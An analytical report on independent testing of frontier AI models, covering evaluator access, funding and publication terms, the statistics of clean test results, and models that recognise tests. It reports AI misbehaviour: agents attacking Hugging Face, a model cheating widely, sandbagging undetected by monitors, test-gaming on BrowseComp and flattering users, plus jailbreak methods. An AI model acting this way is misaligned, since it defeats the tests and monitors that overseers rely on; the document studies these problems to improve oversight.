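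The difference between AL1 and AL2 is easiest to see with rare answers. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it, but a million users asking the same question would get it about 100 times. A tester who can see the model's odds for each next word can calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear. This only works for answers the tester thinks to check.

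A model may learn a dangerous ability that later training suppresses but doesn't remove. A little fine-tuning can bring the ability back, so testers who can fine-tune the model can better estimate the worst a determined user could do with it. In 2023, GPT-4's outside testers said they needed fine-tuning access and didn't have it.

The case for white-box access rests mostly on models with public weights, where researchers have used it to find harmful behaviour that questioning the models did not reveal. In an experiment with a deliberately flawed model, the only team that failed to find the flaw had the least access. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026. They think developers could provide AL2 now.

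All three levels also include at least 20 business days, so most of the tests in the first table fall short of even AL1. Access and time can't fully replace each other, because a tester with deep access needs more time to use it, and even unlimited questioning can't reliably find a secret trigger.

Developers have security reasons for limiting what they share with testers. A tester who knows exactly how the filters work also knows how to get past them, and a leak would give attackers that knowledge. A helpful-only model could help a dishonest tester with a cyberattack. The probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can reveal parts of its design. Testers who work for several companies might also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

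Testers can reduce these risks by using the model through a connection to the developer's computers, so that it never leaves the company, or by reading sensitive documents on site. Developers can issue accounts that expire and limit each tester to the material they need. METR (2026) reports that its staff can log in to most services only from approved devices, and that its researchers can read transcripts only from models they have permission to study.

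These precautions protect secrets better than they contain a model. The break-ins during testing showed that deeper access for hacking tests requires stronger containment as well as better confidentiality. This justifies choosing testers carefully and inspecting their equipment, but it is a poor reason to give them only four days.

### Who pays the tester

METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. It does accept free access to their models and the computing power that comes with it, which it uses for research and engineering as well as tests. It has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and its office is in a research centre that hosts some of the companies' employees.

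SecureBio sometimes asks for-profit developers to cover its costs and otherwise takes no money. It discloses which arrangement applies and never accepts funding that depends on the results.

Accenture has much more at stake. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluation and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A damaging report about Claude could hurt a product that Accenture's consultants sell.

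Anthropic said the money should come from a shared fund or from government, and that it was paying because neither source existed yet. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it. METR largely fits that description, but Accenture doesn't, at least as long as Anthropic is paying it.

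None of this shows that Accenture will slant its findings. A large consulting firm has a reputation to protect, and Anthropic is one of its many clients. METR may depend on developers more in one respect, since it could not do much of its work without their invitations. Even so, METR has published at least one harsh verdict. In May 2026, it reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report on automated AI research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

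### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best experiment on auditors' incentives took place in factories. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat over two years. The plants had to send the state regulator pollution readings from a private auditor. Normally each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. For about half of the plants, picked at random, the researchers changed the system in several ways:

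- They assigned the auditor at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the true figure was 59% according to the back-checks. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so the plant appeared to comply and the number was still believable.

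Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a pollution limit. The same auditors reported more honestly there than for plants that still paid them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

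This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can change the findings, and that honest findings can change what companies do. The evidence about payment alone is weaker, because the researchers changed the choice of auditor, the source of the money and the checking at the same time. If Anthropic and its competitors paid into a shared fund but still chose their own testers, nobody should expect the full effect.

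The result is also hard to apply to AI testing. The plants could not refuse the audit, and the regulator could fine or close them, so an honest reading had consequences. An AI developer that disliked its randomly assigned tester could go without one. Pollution has a standard unit, and an engineer can measure the same chimney twice, whereas two good testers may reasonably disagree about how to measure a model's ability to deceive. Some fields also have so few specialists that random assignment would often mean picking from two or three.

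The Gujarat auditors also invented or altered numbers, but there is no evidence that AI testers do this. A tester who wants to please a developer can do so more subtly, for example by agreeing to a narrow question or softening a conclusion.

Back-checks could still work for AI without a new law. A second tester could repeat a random sample of the first tester's experiments on the same checkpoint, and a third person could check whether the written conclusion follows from the transcripts. Both would need access to the model, so the developer would have to agree in advance.

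### Who may publish what

A tester's sound findings may not reach the public in full. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. OpenAI approved the report even though it described widespread cheating by the model, but readers can't tell whether METR would have written it differently without the approval requirement.

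On 15 October 2026, Anthropic published a more generous set of terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the company is developing three tiers for outside evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact and the evaluator may object in public | None named |
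| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can say that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

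Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The company compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, but banks can't choose or dismiss their inspectors.

The terms were negotiated. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

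SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio's own principles don't let developers hide unfavourable results through redactions, and they commit it to publishing independent reports where disclosure is appropriate. These principles would conflict with the approval requirement if Anthropic refused to approve something. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

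Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also at an early stage and has more limited rights than METR. The September announcement promised that Accenture would have employee-like access, but by October only METR had the top tier of access.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR published its most revealing report from inside a developer on 5 November. METR had studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it was very unsure of that figure.

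The study was separate from the embedded programme. It had begun well before the programme, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It still shows what deep access can add, because METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed the researchers who worked with them. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had previously published, partly because it included the newer models.

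Redactions can also limit a report. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and that METR wrote that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to speed up, increasing the danger METR was warning about.

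That is the best argument for secrecy in this field, because publishing the evidence could do harm. But it also covers information that Anthropic has a commercial reason to hide, and outsiders can't tell which reason is behind a redaction. One important conclusion was that METR had seen no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't judge the reasoning.

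The redactions reduced the evidence the public could see and kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, but they don't seem to have changed the main conclusion. The October terms for embedded evaluators list much narrower grounds for redaction, so as written they would leave more of such a report unredacted. The next dispute may be over what counts as "model architecture".

### What OpenAI has arranged

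OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four outside groups. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have access like an employee's. The arrangements are narrower than that:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried this during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. It plans two public reports.
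- **METR** will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further agreement.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
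- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will analyse models during training. It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Goodfire's work comes closest to the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues described. It also looks the least like an independent test, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models.

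Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show how a contract can affect a finding. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a result is unfavourable. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a model tried to disable a monitor. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

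OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can question. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation. None of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Apollo's duty to inform OpenAI could discourage employees who haven't been approved from raising a problem, since OpenAI would learn of the approach before Apollo heard the details.

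OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Those are fair points about a pilot. The four projects also study useful questions. Three concern training and Apollo's also covers internal use, and most tests before release leave out both. But none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi pointed out, and someone with an employee's access could at least start to check.

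### Models at work before their release

A test shortly before release comes late if the model is already doing important work inside the company. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and its staff were already using such models to build their successors. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a check at release would not have prevented the attack.

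The objection is strongest for hazards that don't need a malicious customer. A model with access to its developer's code could sabotage safety research or weaken monitoring months before the public release. Someone could also steal the model from the company's servers. For these hazards, the important date is the first day of internal use, and a test in the week before launch can only identify dangers the developer has already been exposed to.

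The objection is weaker for misuse by the public. A model that could help a novice grow a dangerous virus poses much less of that risk while only a few thousand employees can use it. The safeguards for customers may also not exist until shortly before launch. Testing at release still makes sense for these hazards, so the objection supports adding earlier tests rather than replacing the later ones.

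Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. They also want every conclusion to lapse when its assumptions stop being true. For example, an auditor might approve a model for internal use on the condition that it can't reach the internet, and the approval would end if the company connected it.

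### What new rules would change

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most specific terms. It treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most kinds of serious risk and most evaluation methods. Charnock and colleagues read it as also requiring access to the model's reasoning and to versions with few safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, but SecureBio still got four days with Astra. That isn't necessarily a breach, since the Code allows exceptions and companies can disagree about what "appropriate" access means.

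In the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, six companies pledged, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI has counted its four new assessments towards this commitment. If short projects with preselected employees are enough to meet it, the Accord adds little to what developers were already offering.

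Governments can also compete for testing time. The United States has asked to test new models before UK AISI does. If a developer has set aside ten business days and the Americans use seven, the British have three left. Letting both test at once or delaying the release would avoid this.

State laws could give testers more bargaining power. NPR reported in September that no law requires third-party evaluation, but that may not be true in Illinois, where SB 315 deals with outside audits of large AI developers. California's AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. That could discourage careless work, but it wouldn't require any developer to hire an auditor.

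California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits over harm. This protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification. But if they could choose among competing certifiers, they would have the same reason as the Gujarat plants to pick a lenient one. The protection would also reduce what developers lose when a certifier misses a hazard.

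*Frontier AI Auditing* offers the most detailed plan for judging an outside audit, a scale of four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence a reader can place in the audit. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all leading developers. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and look at risks across the organisation. At AAL-4, which like AAL-3 is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

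METR's place inside Anthropic looks like a step towards AAL-2, while OpenAI's narrower projects mostly resemble AAL-1 with better access. To address auditors' own incentives, Brundage and colleagues also propose standard contracts, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. They call for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would use government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body could run the back-checks that worked in Gujarat if developers were required to give it access.

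## What does passing a test made of known hazards show?

Even a tester with a month of full access has to decide what to look for, and most start from a list of known hazards. Passing such a test is good evidence that a model seldom fails on requests like those in the test. It is much weaker evidence about very rare failures, and it reveals little about hazards that aren't on the list.

### From a list to a test

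Testers draw known hazards from several sources. Governments keep lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a tester can write laboratory questions about each one. Incident databases collect cases in which an AI system has done harm. A tester can recreate the circumstances of a case and see whether a new model repeats the mistake, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. Red-teamers save the jailbreaks that worked on older models and try them on newer ones. If no suitable list exists, a committee can agree on categories of harm and commission questions for each.

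MLCommons, a nonprofit association that runs AI benchmarks, built its AILuminate benchmark around 12 such categories. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group open to anyone chose them.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical hazards | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical hazards | Nonviolent crimes (including hacking), intellectual property, defamation, hate, privacy |
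| Hazards only in some settings | Specialised advice (medical, legal, financial or electoral), sexual content |

MLCommons then paid three suppliers to write 24,000 English prompts. Half are for practice and half for the official test, with 1,000 per category in each half. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a simple trick, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train on them.

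A panel of AI models judges whether each answer breaks the written rules, because people would take too long to read 12,000 answers for every model. People check a small sample. The share of answers that break the rules determines a grade from Poor to Excellent. A model earns Excellent if that share is no more than 0.1%, or 12 answers in the official test. The lower grades depend on how the model compares with a reference based on the best small models with open weights, so a grade of Good doesn't correspond to a fixed failure rate.

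The rules for judging an answer matter as much as the questions. If a user asks for medical advice, an answer passes as long as it includes a disclaimer, and MLCommons tells graders not to check whether the advice is correct. A chatbot could recommend the wrong dose, add that the user should see a doctor, and pass. Ghosh and colleagues say the benchmark does not cover inaccurate medical advice, bias, environmental damage or attacks by experts. It also does not cover harm that develops over a long conversation, because each test is one question and one answer.

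MLCommons has since added French and a draft benchmark for jailbreaks. It tried 1,200 text prompts on 39 models, using known types of attack such as role-playing, encoding and switching languages. The benchmark measures the "Resilience Gap", which is how far a model's share of safe answers falls under attack. If the share drops from 80% to 60%, the gap is 20 points. This adds attack techniques to the list of harmful subjects, but only techniques that somebody already knows.

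### What zero failures rule out

Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to any of $n$ prompts. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, since the tester has seen only a sample. If the rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent of each other, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

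The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. A model with a higher failure rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of passing.

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that passes all of them could therefore still fail up to about 0.58% of the time, or about 5,800 times in a million similar uses. For a model that passes all 1,000 prompts in one AILuminate category, the upper bound is 0.3%. These bounds are the highest failure rates reasonably consistent with the results, and the true rates may be far lower.

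The bound is too low if the prompts aren't independent, and they rarely are. Writers often produce many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the rest. Suppose the 520 prompts come in groups of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group. Under a standard correction, they count as about 274 independent prompts, and the bound rises to roughly 1.1%.

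To judge how far a clean result should change their minds, readers need to compare how likely it would be under two different failure rates. An upper bound doesn't give them that comparison. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes it for a model that fails either at some rate or at half that rate.

Getting through 520 prompts without a failure is weak evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. A model with the higher rate has a 59% chance of doing so, and one with the lower rate has a 77% chance. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 0.77, which is close to 1, the value that would mean no evidence at all. Someone who began with even odds would still put the probability of the higher rate at about 44%.

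Clean results are far more informative about common failures than about rare ones. If a model fails on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, 458 prompts without a failure shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would pass them all only one time in 100, and a model with the lower rate about one time in ten. If both rates were ten times lower, the tester would need ten times as many prompts to shift the odds by the same amount.

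| Failure rates compared | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold | Chance that the worse model passes 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 458 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 4,602 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 46,049 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 460,514 | 99.5% |

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, so it doesn't carry much authority on its own. But anyone can check the algebra, and Kaur says the mathematics is elementary and dates from 1983. The failure rates are more open to question because they are assumptions rather than measurements. The comparison with half the rate is also demanding. It should be easier to tell a model that fails 0.1% of the time from one that never fails, but even then, 520 prompts without a failure give a likelihood ratio of only 0.59.

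The arithmetic is most worrying for hazards where a single failure could be catastrophic. A 0.01% rate of defamatory answers might be tolerable, but the same rate of useful help with a biological weapon probably wouldn't be. With 100,000 prompts, which Kaur takes as a practical limit, a clean result can't halve the odds if the failure rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur doesn't claim that any weapons category has a rate that low, since nobody has good measurements.

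Skilled red teaming can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed set of prompts. Suppose a campaign detects a hazard in 90% of the models that have one and raises a false alarm on 10% of those that don't. If it finds nothing, the odds of a hazard fall by a factor of nine. In the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts with no failures. But if the campaign also raised an alarm on 85% of safe models, finding nothing would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Interpreting a clean result therefore requires the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate.

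To estimate the 90% figure, testers have to run the campaign on a model they know has the hazard. Developers routinely build models that could serve this purpose, according to Kaur, but almost none of them publish how often the test detected the hazard.

### Why more questions don't help with unlisted hazards

These calculations apply only to failures that the questions could reveal. Adding more questions about nerve gas, for example, will not expose a danger unrelated to chemistry.

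Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models carry a serious hazard, and that in 60 of those 100 the hazard is on the tester's list. The test catches 90% of the listed hazards and none of the unlisted ones, and it never raises a false alarm. It stops 54 models and passes 946, of which 46 are hazardous. Six of those have listed hazards that the test missed, and 40 have unlisted hazards. A pass therefore lowers the probability of a hazard from 10% to 4.9%.

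If the tester adds questions until the test catches every listed hazard, it will stop another six models. That leaves 40 hazardous models among 940, or 4.3%. In general, if the prior probability of a listed hazard is $\ell$, that of an unlisted hazard is $u$, and the sensitivity to listed hazards is $s$, the risk that remains after a pass is

$$\frac{\ell(1-s) + u}{1 - \ell s}.$$

Even with perfect sensitivity, the test can only reduce the remaining risk to $u/(1-\ell)$. A developer with a release threshold of 4% could never justify a release with this test alone, however long it became. Combining the original test with an open-ended search that caught a quarter of the unlisted hazards would reduce the remaining risk to 3.8%, lower than perfect sensitivity alone could bring it.

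The result depends heavily on how complete the list is, which nobody knows. If only one of the ten percentage points of risk came from unlisted hazards, passing a perfect test of the listed ones would reduce the risk to 1.1%. A list that complete may be realistic for a product with a long history of accidents, but it is harder to believe for AI models, whose abilities have changed so much from one year to the next.

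The example may be too pessimistic in treating a pass as no evidence about unlisted hazards. Training a model to refuse help with known weapons might also lead it to refuse help with a weapon nobody thought of. Whether it does depends on how well the model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

### From the test to real use

The 3/n bound applies only to uses that resemble the test. If users make a type of request that the test leaves out, a clean result gives no upper bound on how often the model fails on those requests.

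Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that real people had asked chatbots. Prompts in the test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. This is only limited evidence against the test sets, because requests for dangerous help ought to look different from ordinary ones. A better comparison would use real attackers' requests, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of them.

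Ghosh and colleagues had the same difficulty. They considered using real conversations almost impossible, partly because of privacy, so AILuminate relies on prompts that contractors invented. Fifteen volunteers checked whether samples of 30 to 50 prompts seemed realistic. Their check can weed out absurd prompts, but it can't show whether the proportions of different kinds of prompts match real use.

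Good behaviour also has to carry over to different wordings of the same request. A model may refuse a question in plain English but answer it in another language, in code, or in the past tense, as if the user were asking about history. The same problem arises when a developer trains a model on the test questions, but it can occur even if the developer never saw them.

The French company PRISM Eval studied this for MLCommons by automatically rewriting prompts to get around a model's defences. In a preliminary analysis, the attacks' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of rewriting. Techniques that worked well on one AI system often worked less well on another, so a fixed library of attacks may test some models better than others. To show how far a pass applies beyond the test, Kaur recommends that developers also report how a model does on reworded requests and new types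 of attack.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave well only because it has recognised the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects the statistics, using the example of a company that runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant it plans to use 10,000 times. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and will deliberately write insecure code.

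If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code at random in 1% of tasks, it would almost certainly do so at least once in 1,000 tests. A clean result would therefore lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant could recognise every test, it could write secure code in all 1,000 and insecure code later. A clean result would then leave the probability at 50%.

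Passing the tests is much weaker evidence of alignment even if a misaligned assistant can recognise only some of them. Suppose a misaligned assistant would recognise 80% of 1,000 tests and behave well in those. Only the other 200 could reveal its misalignment, so an assistant that passes every test still has a 12% probability of being misaligned.

A model can detect a test and behave differently during it without having desires or being conscious. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced the exhaust while they were running. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model could learn something similar in training without anyone intending it.

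The best recent measurement of how well models recognize tests is *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, some of them from UK AISI, showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. A model's score is how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best within each of the three companies whose closed models the researchers studied.

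Three leading models identified transcripts from a selection of famous benchmarks as tests in more than 83% of their answers on average. This weakens the case for standard tests of behaviour in particular, because the more widely researchers use a set of questions, the more likely a model's training data is to mention it.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show only that the models can recognise tests. A model in normal use may never consider whether it is being tested, or may consider it and behave no differently. The real transcripts came from public sources and may not match a developer's actual traffic. The researchers also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

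Developers usually check whether a model recognises a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks that the situation seems artificial. The rate of such remarks has varied widely. It rose from 20% to 80% on Anthropic's tests during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of the 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026). *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports extremely low rates, but treats them as a minimum because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

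In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested, which it did not always put into words. A model's internal activity can provide another clue. In all six models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple statistical tool could use that activity to tell test prompts from real ones better than chance. But using this method on a closed model requires white-box access.

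### Does recognition change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed. Anthropic tried to answer the question for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, by suppressing the internal activity associated with being in a test. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and to help with misuse, while other tests showed little change, according to the system card results quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

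One interpretation is that real users will see somewhat more misuse than the tests suggested. Another is that suspicion helps the model identify malicious requests, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real attacker. thezvi thought Anthropic could easily have tested which explanation was right. The intervention had little effect on awareness that the model did not express, so recognition might have a larger effect than the experiment showed.

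Other studies also disagree about whether a model's remarks about being in a test affect its behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one group changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing such remarks. Another group made similar changes to the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. A likely reason is that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes research in which the two varied independently.

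A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To look for this in Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another Claude model read 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher checked the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging.

Since a model might hide its intentions, Anthropic also looked for tasks on which scores had dropped sharply during training. It found eight among about 200. Three of these were weapons-related tasks on which scores dropped because later versions refused more often.

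A separate test was meant to measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, and still succeed once in use. Anthropic couldn't get the model to perform properly on this test and had no replacement ready. Anthropic therefore lacked good evidence about the ability that would make a long run of clean results misleading.

By September, OpenAI had found that when testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Nobody has shown that Astra does this without instructions, but reading its reasoning would not be a reliable way to find out.

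Test recognition was also why Apollo Research decided not to assess Claude Opus 4.6 formally. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the model's frequent remarks that it was being tested made the results unreliable. Apollo was right not to issue a reassuring report, but its decision left readers of the system card without an independent view of the model's behaviour.

Cases like this help explain why the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Some testers now measure whether models recognise a test as well as how they behave in it. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), four models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The institute checked whether they would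 sabotage safety research and whether they could tell the simulation from real use.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters most for tests of behaviour, which are meant to show what the model does when it thinks the consequences are real. A separate filter that scans for biological content will treat a tester's request like anyone else's, so its test results should carry over better to real use.

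A model can also exploit a test to get a higher score. On BrowseComp, which measures how well a model finds obscure facts on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes found answers in ways the designers hadn't intended. When Anthropic found three more such cases and marked them wrong, the score fell only slightly, from 83.97% to 83.73%.

### What lists are good for

Lists of known hazards are still worth using because every model gets the same questions, so testers can compare models and repeat the test a year later. An automated test also costs much less than weeks of expert red teaming, so a developer can afford to run it on every checkpoint.

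Lists of known hazards are particularly useful for catching old failures that return. Training a model for a new purpose can undo an earlier fix, and nobody may notice unless someone tries the old attack again, as OpenAI does with its new models. Once someone discovers a new hazard, testers can add it to the list and check every later model for it with little extra work.

A clean result on a few hundred good prompts is strong evidence that a model rarely produces common harms, such as insults or advice on shoplifting. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts in a row, and seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined have at least that many.

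Comparing two models takes more data. If one model fails 0.5% of the time and another 1%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench, the tester would detect it only 23% of the time. The 12,000 official AILuminate prompts are enough for an overall comparison at those rates, but the 1,000 in a single category aren't. Errors by the automatic graders add uncertainty, sometimes so much that a model could belong in any of several grades.

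Developers could make these results more useful by reporting them precisely. In its card for Claude 2, for example, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not disclose how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would get a harmful response. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and attempts.

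Instead of writing "no harmful outputs observed" in a system card, a developer could report no failures in 520 attempts, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.58% on similar requests. The developer could also name the hazards that nobody tested.

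## What do list-based tests miss when the hazard is new?

A tester who misses a hazard seldom finds out. Drug laboratories sometimes do, because they keep the data from old samples and can search it years later for drugs they hadn't known about. They can then count some of the drugs their lists left out. AI developers have no comparable counts, but OpenAI has described two of its own failures in detail: a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

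### How a laboratory recognises a drug

A forensic laboratory usually begins by pushing a sample through a column that separates its compounds. Each compound comes out after a characteristic time, called its retention time. A mass spectrometer then measures the mass of the compound and of the fragments it breaks the compound into. The analyst compares the results with a library of known drugs.

The laboratory also needs a reference standard, a pure sample of the drug, to be certain of a match. Buying one for every new drug would cost too much, according to *How to perform spectrum-based LC-HR-MS screening for more than 1,000 NPS*. *Molecular Networking* adds that standards for the newest drugs may not be on sale.

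When a drug isn't in the library, the instrument may record its signal, but the analyst has nothing to match it with. Drug makers exploit this by slightly altering known molecules. By October 2022, countries had reported more than 1,150 new psychoactive substances to the United Nations, according to *Classification of Mass Spectral Data*. Spinella, Altieri and colleagues (2026) presented a saliva test in *A Comprehensive HPLC-HRMS/MS Targeted Screening Method to Detect 90 New Psychoactive Substances* because most existing methods cover only a few of these drugs and often miss the newest classes entirely. Their test covers 90, less than a tenth of the reported total.

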